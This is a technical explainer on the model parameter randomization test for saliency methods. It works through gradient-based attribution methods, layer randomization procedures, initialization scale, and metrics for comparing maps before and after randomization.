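# The model parameter randomization test for saliency methods

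## What the test checks and the methods it is applied to

The model parameter randomization test checks saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input, usually pixels of an image, that mattered for a neural network's output. The tester computes a saliency map from a trained network, replaces some or all of the learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same input, and compares the two. The method passes if the maps differ clearly and fails if they stay nearly the same, because a map that barely changes when the learned weights are replaced can hardly reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran it on image classifiers, though the same comparison is possible for any explanation method and any model with parameters.

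Saliency maps need a check of this kind because nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that when a map highlights an odd spot, a viewer cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that every empirical evaluation they could think of had the same problem. The randomization test avoids it because the tester only has to know whether two maps differ, not which map is right.

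### A trained classifier and its saliency map

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Most layers then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bottom layer is nearest the image, and the top layer is nearest the scores. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score. It does not change the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers, so whatever the network has learned is in its weights.

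$S_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ for input $x$. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities, but saliency methods tend to start from the score itself. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores for visualising classifiers.

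A saliency map for $x$ and $c$ is an array of the same shape as $x$ that gives each input feature a score for its importance to $S_c(x)$. Software usually displays it as a heat map. Some methods give both positive and negative scores, which the user can either keep (a signed map) or replace with their absolute values (an absolute map).

### The saliency methods

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly measures how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

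$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{g×i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Its purpose is to estimate contributions rather than rates. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. They also show that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that hands the score down from layer to layer in shares, reduces to this product in networks with piecewise linear activations, provided the bias terms enter the calculation.

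*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with multiplying the gradient by the image. A pixel with value zero always gets importance zero, so if black is zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. An edge in the image can also appear in the map even when the gradient has no edge there.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with a different defect of the plain gradient, called saturation. Take a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives the input no importance, although the input is the sole reason that the output is 1 and not 0. The remedy is to choose a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image, and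 to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x} \, d\alpha$$

where the derivative is the ordinary gradient at each point of the line. In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the input gets an importance of 1. That is exactly the rise in the output, and not by accident: the entries of an integrated-gradients map always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

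SmoothGrad tackles visual noise. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter. They moved an image a short way in a random direction, so short that the start and the end looked the same to a person, and saw the derivatives for a single pixel swing widely along the way. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $N$ times and averages the $N$ maps:

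$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

Each $g_i$ is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $E$ can be the gradient or another gradient-based method. Smilkov and colleagues thought the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values, and using more than about 50 samples changed the maps little. A variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging makes the map describe a neighbourhood of the image and a little less exact about the image itself.

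Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Let $f$ be the value that went into a ReLU on the way up and $R$ the signal that arrives at the same ReLU on the way down. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $f$ was positive and passes on zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that $R$ itself be positive:

$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0] \cdot R$$

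Suppose three ReLUs have inputs 2, −1 and 3 and receive backward signals of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary backpropagation sends on −0.5, 0 and 0.7, while guided backpropagation also drops the negative signal and sends on 0, 0 and 0.7. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) designed this rule in *Striving for Simplicity* to show which part of an image activates a given unit. They dropped the negative signals because these belong to neurons that lower the unit's activation. The resulting pictures are very sharp, but they are no longer the gradient of any particular function, and Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. Guided backpropagation belongs to a family called modified backpropagation, whose methods send a score back through the network by rules other than the ordinary gradient.

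Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works higher up in the network. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, slides small filters over its input and produces one grid of numbers, a feature map, for each filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaning and position. For each one they average the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of the grid, and use the average as a weight:

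$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GC}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM is meant to locate the evidence for one class as opposed to another, such as the cat rather than the dog in the same photograph. Its final ReLU discards evidence against the class, so the map has no negative entries. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, and must be enlarged to the size of the image.

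Guided Grad-CAM combines the last two methods in order to get both sharp detail and a focus on one class. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the map from guided backpropagation:

$$E_{\text{GGC}} = E_{\text{GC}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

### Why a map has to depend on the weights

Suppose a classifier keeps confusing two species of bird, and an engineer looks at saliency maps to find out why. The confusion arose in training, so its cause is somewhere in the weights. The test replaces the weights with random numbers, after which the network can no longer classify images. If the maps still look the same, they don't depend on what the network learned about birds, so they contain no information about the mistake.

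Adebayo and colleagues argue more generally that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that do not alter its output. Whether an invariance is a problem depends on the task. Debugging a model depends on its weights, so a method whose maps are invariant to the weights is unsuitable for it. The same method may still be useful for other tasks. For instance, its maps could reflect the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues accept such maps for tasks where knowing the architecture alone is enough.

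A simple example is the function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every $x$. If training produces the weights (3, 0.1), the map marks the first input as the more important one. Replacing the weights with the random draws (−0.2, 0.9) changes the map to (−0.2, 0.9), which ranks the second input higher. The gradient necessarily passes the test here because its map consists of the weights being randomized.

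Gradient × input gives a less clear-cut result on the same function. At the input (5, 0), its map is (15, 0) before randomization and (−1, 0) after. The first entry changes in sign and size, but its absolute value is larger than the second's both times, and would be for any non-zero $w_1$, because the second input is zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same maps. Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ in their formula for the linear case, which would break completeness but would not change any ranking. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no counterpart on this function because it has no ReLUs or feature maps.

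Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a good method should then give them identical maps, a property they call implementation invariance. So maps should depend on the weights only through the function the network computes. The test is consistent with this, because a network with random weights computes a function quite different from the trained one's.

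Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a method than failing it, because sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for explaining learned behaviour. A procedure that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and returned the resulting noise as its map would pass, since the map would change completely with every change of weights, but it would explain nothing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that the condition is necessary but suspect that it is too weak to separate the existing methods.

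They also find that a sound method could fail the test. Failure disqualifies a method only if there is reason to expect a trained network and a random one to produce different maps for the image at hand. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on a black background, the digit is the only thing in each picture, so a sound method could reasonably highlight it for both networks.

### The edge detector

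An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in brightness, always fails the test, whatever the image or network. It uses no model or training data, so randomizing the network's parameters does not change its output.

An edge detector does not explain a classifier, but its output can easily be mistaken for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with saliency maps for three photographs. The maps were made with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Several maps looked very similar to the edge images. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps changed least when the model's parameters were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation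 and guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the originals.

The resemblance is misleading because people expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline. A viewer who sees the outline highlighted takes it as confirmation of their own explanation and learns nothing about the network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore hold that visual inspection alone cannot show whether a method depends on the model.

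They also show, for a very small network, where the edges come from. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,\,l} w_{kl} \, a_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

where $k$ and $l$ each run over −1, 0 and 1. The filter is the same everywhere, so only the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs around a pixel can make its value differ from its neighbour's. In a uniform patch of the image all positions have the same pattern, and the map is flat. At an edge some of the ReLUs switch on or off, and the map changes. None of this requires a trained filter. A random one will also trace edges, though with other values. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that something similar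 happens in networks with many layers, but the small case is enough to show that a map full of crisp outlines is no evidence of learning.

### Where the test came from

The idea first appeared in a short ICLR 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and Been Kim of Google Brain. They made the broad claim that networks with random weights give maps that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features of the image, which the architecture picks out even without training.

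Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to the workshop paper within months. *A Note about* attributed the similarity of their own method's maps to the way the workshop paper compared them. They claimed only that the paper had not shown such methods to be untrustworthy, not that they themselves had shown the methods to be trustworthy.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2018 with Michael Muelly and Moritz Hardt as additional authors, superseded the workshop paper and responded to these objections. It narrowed the claim to some methods and named the procedure. It also gave a rationale for the procedure, which Adebayo and colleagues borrowed from randomization tests in statistics. In such a test, a researcher computes a quantity from real data, scrambles the part of the data that should matter, and computes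 the quantity again. If scrambling makes no difference, the quantity does not reflect that part. The paper also introduced the data randomization test, which compares the maps of a network trained on the real labels with those of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels.

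## How to randomize the network

Adebayo and colleagues randomize the network by resetting layers, which means overwriting their weights with random values without retraining. They do this in three ways. Complete randomization resets every layer at once, cascading randomization resets the layers cumulatively from the top down, and independent randomization resets a single layer while the others keep their trained weights.

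### What stays fixed

The tester computes both maps with the same input $x$, explained class $c$ and saliency method settings, so that only the network's weights differ.

Much software explains whichever class the network currently ranks first, and randomization can change that class. If the trained network ranks "junco" (a small bird) first and the reset copy ranks "speedboat" first, their maps could differ just because they explain different classes. Sundararajan and Taly avoided this by explaining the image's original label at every stage of randomization.

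The settings include the baseline input and number of steps for integrated gradients, the noise level for SmoothGrad, and the layer that Grad-CAM uses. For SmoothGrad, the tester should also save the random noise arrays and reuse them for the reset network. As a precaution, the tester can compute the trained network's map twice before resetting anything. If the two maps differ, something other than the weights is varying. A common cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, which the tester has to disable.

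### The procedures

Let the layers run from 1 at the bottom to $L$ at the top. Complete randomization needs only one comparison:

1. Compute the trained network's map for $x$ and $c$, and save it as the reference.
2. Replace the weights of all layers with random values.
3. Compute the map again with the same $x$, $c$ and settings.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the reference.

Cascading randomization works its way down from the top:

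1. Compute and save the reference map.
2. Replace the weights of layer $L$ with random values.
3. Compute the map and compare it with the reference.
4. Go down one layer and reset it too. Leave the layers above with the random values they already have.
5. Return to step 3, and stop after the comparison that follows the reset of layer 1.

Because step 4 keeps the earlier draws, each network differs from the previous one in a single layer. If the tester redrew all the values at every step, some of the change between steps would come from the new draws in higher layers.

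Independent randomization repairs each layer before it touches the next:

1. Compute and save the reference map.
2. Reset one layer, with all other layers as trained.
3. Compute the map and compare it with the reference.
4. Put the layer's trained weights back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other layer.

A program that omits step 4 runs a cascade by mistake.

The cascade can also run in the bottom-up order, from layer 1 to layer $L$. Adebayo and colleagues include one such "reverse" cascade in their appendix. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write $\hat f^{\,t}_l$ for a network reset from the top down to layer $l$ and $\hat f^{\,b}_l$ for one reset from the bottom up to layer $l$. For three layers, listed from bottom to top, with T for trained and R for random, the comparisons are:

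| Comparison | Cascading | Bottom-up | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T T R | R T T | T T R |
| 2 | T R R | R R T | T R T |
| 3 | R R R | R R R | R T T |

Both cascades end in complete randomization, so a tester who has run either one already has that result.

The layer-by-layer procedures require more computation than complete randomization. With 17 groups of layers and 200 images, a cascade requires 18 maps per image, including the original, or 3,600 for each saliency method. Complete randomization requires 400. With SmoothGrad averaging over 50 noisy copies, the cascade would require 180,000 backward passes.

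### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The input is $x = (2, 1)$. The first hidden unit has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (1, −1), so their values are 3 and 1, and both ReLUs are active. The output weights are (1, 2), which gives a score of 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5.

The gradient adds up the hidden units' weights, each multiplied by its output weight:

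$$1 \cdot (1, 1) + 2 \cdot (1, -1) = (3, -1)$$

Guided backpropagation gives the same map, because the signals that reach the two ReLUs from above, 1 and 2, are both positive.

Resetting the output weights to (−2, 1) changes the gradient to −2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) = (−1, −3). Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and keeps the positive one, which leaves (1, −1). Such maps can be compared by their cosine, $\cos(a, b) = a \cdot b \,/\, (\|a\| \|b\|)$, which is 1 for maps that point in the same direction and 0 for maps at right angles. The cosine with the original map is 0 for the gradient and 0.89 for guided backpropagation.

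Next, put the output weights back and reset only the hidden weights, to (−1, 3) and (1, −1). Both hidden units now have the value 1. Both methods give 1 · (−1, 3) + 2 · (1, −1) = (1, 1), whose cosine with the original map is 0.45. Combining the two resets completes the cascade:

| Weights reset | Gradient | Cosine | Guided backpropagation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1) | 1 | (3, −1) | 1 |
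| Output only | (−1, −3) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0.89 |
| Hidden only | (1, 1) | 0.45 | (1, 1) | 0.45 |
| Both | (3, −7) | 0.66 | (1, −1) | 0.89 |

The random weights drawn for the table make guided backpropagation look less sensitive than the gradient to the top layer, and other draws would have given different results. With output weights (2, 1), both signals are positive and both methods give (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. With (−1, −2), guided backpropagation gives an empty map, while the gradient gives the original map with its signs reversed. In the last row of the table, the second hidden unit happened to draw the same weights it had before, so guided backpropagation gives the same map with both layers reset as with only the output reset.

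Two pixels are also too few to compare maps reliably by cosine. Two random directions in a plane have an absolute cosine of at least 0.89 about 30 per cent of the time. For maps with 784 independent random entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, chance cosines have a standard deviation of only about 0.036. The toy network illustrates how a reset affects a map, but it is no guide to how either method behaves in general.

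### What each procedure isolates

Complete randomization tests whether a map depends on the learned weights at all, but it cannot show which layers matter. Hedström and colleagues nevertheless suggest that comparing the trained network only with a fully random one may be the more consistent test, because it avoids the side effects of partly trained, partly random networks.

Those side effects follow from how a network computes its gradient. In a ReLU network with fully connected layers, let $W_l$ be the weight matrix of layer $l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU in that layer and a 0 for every inactive one. With $w_L$ for the output weights of class $c$, the gradient is

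$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^\top D_1 \, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1} \, w_L$$

Whether a ReLU is active depends only on the image and on the layers up to and including its own. Resetting the top layer therefore changes only $w_L$ in the product, while resetting the bottom layer changes $W_1$ and usually the pattern of active ReLUs in every layer.

So a cascade from the top leaves much of the computation intact for most of its steps. After 8 of 17 steps, the nine lowest blocks still have their trained weights and process the image exactly as before. The filters nearest the image stay trained until the last step. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a good method's map should therefore change only a limited amount in such a cascade.

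A cascade also cannot measure how much each layer contributes. If resetting the top layer already brings the similarity to zero, the remaining steps can show little more, even if the map depends heavily on the lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues use independent randomization to find out how much a map depends on lower as opposed to higher layers. This method does not separate the layers perfectly, because the trained layers above a reset layer receive values unlike those they were trained on. In the toy network, new hidden weights changed the hidden values from (3, 1) to (1, 1), although the output weights stayed the same.

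In the bottom-up order, randomizing the first layer already disturbs the whole forward computation. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The maps tended to lose their similarity to the originals faster in the bottom-up order, and the differences between saliency methods became smaller. The ranking of the methods seemed to change only slightly.

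To find the cause, they reset either just the first layer or just the last, and computed relevance maps for an intermediate layer and for the final output. Resetting the first layer disrupted both maps, while resetting the last layer had a smaller effect, and only on the output map. They conclude that the bottom-up order is more effective at randomizing what the model computes, though they call for more experiments to validate this conclusion.

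Bottom-up randomization can also fail to detect that a method ignores the top layers, because resetting the bottom layer can still change the method's maps greatly. Detecting this requires a network with a random top and a trained bottom. The two cascades therefore complement each other, and independent randomization covers the cases between them.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of network. The largest was an Inception v3 model pre-trained on ImageNet, with a top-five test accuracy of 93.9 per cent. An Inception block contains several filters of different sizes, so they reset whole blocks instead of single layers. In each block, they reset the filter weights, biases and batch normalization variables. The full cascade had 17 phases.

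Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network, a small convolutional neural network (CNN), on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, each followed by pooling, which shrinks the feature maps. After these came a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer for ten classes. The third network was a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, in this case with 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units. The CNN reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on test images and the perceptron 98.7 per cent. In both networks, the researchers reset one layer at a time, either cumulatively or independently.

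In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo et al. drew the new parameter values from a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution without its extreme tails. For the CNN, this distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. They repeated the randomization with a uniform distribution and obtained the same results.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also applies complete randomization on its own to an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The paper resets all the network's weights, biases and other variables and compares the guided backpropagation maps from before and after.

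### How much the network loses

A tester can measure the network's accuracy to check that a reset has damaged it. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues measured the accuracy of Inception v3 on 1,000 images after resetting each block in the cascade. The trained network's accuracy was 97 per cent before any reset.

Hedström and colleagues found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.001 as soon as they randomized one layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom of the network. That is chance level for 1,000 classes.

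Accuracy shows that a reset has worked, but it is a poor measure of how much learned structure remains. Randomizing only the output layer reduces accuracy to chance, just as randomizing every layer does, but it leaves nearly all the trained filters intact.

Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, but random filters still pass on much of the image. The workshop paper cites an experiment in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio classified MNIST digits with an error of only 2 per cent using the features of an untrained CNN with three hidden layers.

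Resetting a single layer can also change the network's output surprisingly little. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy a signal past one or more layers and add it to their output. Binder and colleagues reset one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34 and, for three images, plotted the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The old and new scores were still clearly correlated, because the skip connection carried most of the signal around the random layer. Their layer-wise relevance propagation maps also stayed largely the same, as they should when the function has barely changed.

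This is consistent with the collapse that Hedström and colleagues measured in ResNet-18, because neither the first nor the last layer of a ResNet has a skip connection around it. But it means that testers who use independent randomization should check the network's output after every reset, since an unchanged map is evidence against a method only if the reset changed the network's function.

### Choosing the random values

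The uniform repeat in the 2018 experiments suggests that the shape of the distribution matters little. Its scale is a separate choice. A unit with $n$ inputs, its fan-in, adds up $n$ products of a weight and an input. If the weights have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the inputs have an average square of $q$, the sum has an average square of $n \sigma^2 q$. A ReLU then sets about half of these sums to zero, which leaves

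$$q_{\text{next}} = \frac{n \sigma^2}{2} \, q$$

Signals keep their size from layer to layer if $\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$. This choice is called He initialization and is common for ReLU networks. Binder and colleagues used it to reset their networks.

The second convolution of the 2018 CNN has 5 × 5 filters over 32 channels, so its fan-in is 800 and its He scale is $\sqrt{2/800} = 0.05$. If its weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01, the layer reduces the signal's average square to 800 · 0.0001 / 2 = 4 per cent, and so its typical size to a fifth. The first convolution has a single grey input channel, so its fan-in is 25 and its He scale is 0.28. There, the same standard deviation shrinks the signal about 28-fold.

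Normalizing the maps hides this shrinkage. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which makes a map look the same whether its raw values are large or tiny. Sundararajan and Taly also stretched each of their MNIST maps to the full range of brightness, but they printed the sum of the raw integrated-gradients scores underneath. The sums approached zero as the cascade went on, because completeness ties them to the score for the original label, which had collapsed. Part of that collapse probably came from the small random weights alone.

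In some networks, the scale of the random weights has no effect on a normalized map. If a ReLU network has no biases, normalization layers or skip connections, multiplying all the weights of a layer by 0.2 leaves the same ReLUs active and multiplies the whole gradient by 0.2, so the normalized map stays the same. Scale can matter in a network with skip connections. A block with a skip connection outputs $x + F(x)$, and if the random weights in $F$ are very small, the block passes $x$ on almost unchanged. Small random weights can therefore scramble such a network less than weights of the usual size.

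The safest default is to reinitialize the weights the way the network's designers would before training. The random copy is then a plausible untrained network of the same architecture, which Adebayo and colleagues set out to compare with the trained one.

Another option is to shuffle a layer's trained weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of gradient-based saliency methods, lists this alongside random initialization. Shuffling keeps every value, so it preserves the layer's scale exactly, but it also preserves the share of positive and negative weights, which can make the disturbance too mild. In the toy network, the output weights (1, 2) can only become (2, 1), the draw that left both methods with a cosine of 0.8.

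### Biases and normalization

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. Keeping the trained biases leaves some learned information in a supposedly random network. Setting the biases to zero, their usual value before training, or drawing them at random removes that information. If they are drawn at random, their size relative to the signal matters.

Suppose a unit has 800 inputs with a typical size of 0.1, and its weights and bias are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its weighted sum has a typical size of $0.01 \cdot \sqrt{800} \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.028$, well above that of the bias. The ReLU reduces this to about 0.02. In a similar next layer, the weighted sum is only about 0.006, which is smaller than the typical bias. From that layer on, the biases determine which ReLUs are active more than the image does. Maps from such a network may therefore change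 for reasons largely unrelated to the loss of learned weights.

Batch normalization complicates the reset further. It subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Training sets all four, but only the scale and shift are trainable parameters. The mean and standard deviation are statistics computed from the training images. Adebayo and colleagues describe their reset as covering "batch-norm variables" in one place and "other trainable variables" in another, and the second phrase would normally exclude the stored statistics.

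The effect of resetting the filters depends on what the tester does with the stored batch normalization statistics. If the tester keeps the old statistics, normalization divides each channel by a standard deviation computed for the original filters, so small random weights still produce small outputs. If the tester instead collects new statistics by passing some images through the reset network, normalization brings every channel back to a standard size, and the scale of the random weights largely cancels out. The tester can also return the statistics to their starting values, usually a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The tester cannot draw the stored variances from a distribution centred on zero, because a variance cannot be negative.

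### Layer groups and repeated draws

Large networks have too many layers to run a comparison after each one, so testers reset layers in groups. For ResNet-50, Binder and colleagues first reset the output layer, then the 16 residual blocks one at a time, moving down through the network. For DenseNet-121, which has many more such units, they reset three at a time.

How layers are grouped affects the curve of similarity against steps. A group counts as one step whether it contains one layer or ten, so "similarity after five steps" means different things for different networks. Averages over the curve also depend on the grouping. If a tester splits the top block into ten steps and resets each remaining block in one step, the average mostly reflects the top block. Each convolution should at least be in the same group as its normalization layer.

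The last choice is how many times to repeat the procedure with new random weights. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues averaged each point over 200 images and drew a band of one standard deviation around the curve. This band shows how much the results vary between images, but not how much they would change with another draw of weights. Adding more images does not help, because all of them can share the same unrepresentative network.

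Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the average similarity between draws, $s$ the standard deviation between images within a draw, $m$ the number of draws and $n$ the number of images for each. If every draw gets its own images, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{mn}}$$

If $\tau = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, one draw with 200 images has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly all of it from variation between draws. Five draws with 40 images each require the same number of randomized maps but have a standard error of about 0.023. Binder and colleagues show maps from five different seeds, the numbers that start a random generator, for a VGG-16 network with its upper layers reset. Even five seeds let a reader see which features of a map recur across draws and which appear in only one.

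## How to compare the maps before and after

A raw map for a 299 × 299 colour image contains 268,203 scores, and the tester has to turn two such maps into one number. The tester must choose how to combine the colour channels, how to rescale the maps, whether to keep the signs, and which similarity measure to apply, and each choice can change the result.

### From raw scores to comparable maps

A colour image has three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Binder and colleagues distinguish gradient maps that average the three from gradient maps that take their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a pixel has the scores 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the average is 0 and the norm is 0.65, so the pixel is irrelevant in one map and important in the other. The norm is also never negative, so it discards the signs before the tester has decided whether to keep them.

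The tester should compare the arrays of scores, not the coloured heat maps drawn from them. Image-comparison software often converts pictures to greyscale first, and *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) shows that visibly different colours can then get a similarity of about 0.99. If a heat map uses red for positive scores and an equally bright blue for negative ones, the conversion would hide which scores are positive and which are negative.

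The maps also need a common scale, because a random network's gradients can be far smaller than a trained network's. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to the range from −1 to 1, which Binder and colleagues describe as dividing by the largest absolute value and Hedström and colleagues describe as normalizing by the minimum and maximum. For a map with values from −1 to 4, dividing by 4 keeps zero at zero, but stretching the map to fill the whole range moves zero to −0.6, so pixels with no importance get negative scores.

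Dividing a map by its maximum, or rescaling it by its minimum and maximum, makes the scale depend on one or two extreme pixels. Suppose one pixel in a map of 10,000 has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0.1. If the bright pixel rises to 2 after randomization, dividing by the maximum halves every other score, although the original values of those pixels have not changed. Larger maps do not solve this problem. Most statistics stabilize as the number of pixels grows, but the maximum keeps rising. For example, the largest of 784 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average, and the largest of 50,000 is about 4.2.

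Binder and colleagues therefore divide each map by the square root of its second moment, which is the average of its squared scores. For a map $A$ with height $H$ and width $W$, the rescaled score at position $(h, w)$ is

$$\tilde A_{hw} = \frac{A_{hw}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h', w'} A_{h'w'}^2}}$$

In the example, the 9,999 ordinary pixels now get 0.995 before randomization and 0.981 after it, a change of about 1.5 per cent. The formula resembles division by the standard deviation, but it measures distance from zero instead of from the map's mean. Binder and colleagues prefer zero because it stands for "no contribution" in all the methods they compare, whereas the mean score has no particular meaning. They accept scaling by the maximum for display, since a picture needs a bounded range of brightness, but they object to using it for measurement.

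The last choice is whether to keep the signs of the scores or compare absolute values. If randomization turns a map with the scores (3, −2, 1) into (−3, 2, −1), the two maps are exact opposites, but they become identical once the signs are dropped. The right choice depends on whether the signs carry meaning for the method. They do for integrated gradients, where dropping them can reverse the test's conclusion.

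### Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG

Adebayo and colleagues compared each pair of maps using the Spearman rank correlation of their signed values and of their absolute values. For ImageNet only, they also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), because these measures suit natural photographs better than the artificial-looking images of MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

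Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank in the map and correlates the two lists of ranks. For $n$ pixels without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. The maps (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2) have the ranks (4, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 1, 2). Each pixel's rank differs by 1, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. The drop from 0.9 to 0.4 at the first pixel counts only through its rank.

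Rank correlation also does not depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. Every pixel has equal weight, so a large background can outweigh the object. Suppose an object covers 5 per cent of the pixels, and two maps both score every object pixel above every background pixel, but order the pixels independently at random within each group. Their rank correlation is only $3 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.14$, although a viewer would see the same object highlighted in both. Ties can instead raise the correlation, as when both maps have many zeros in the same places.

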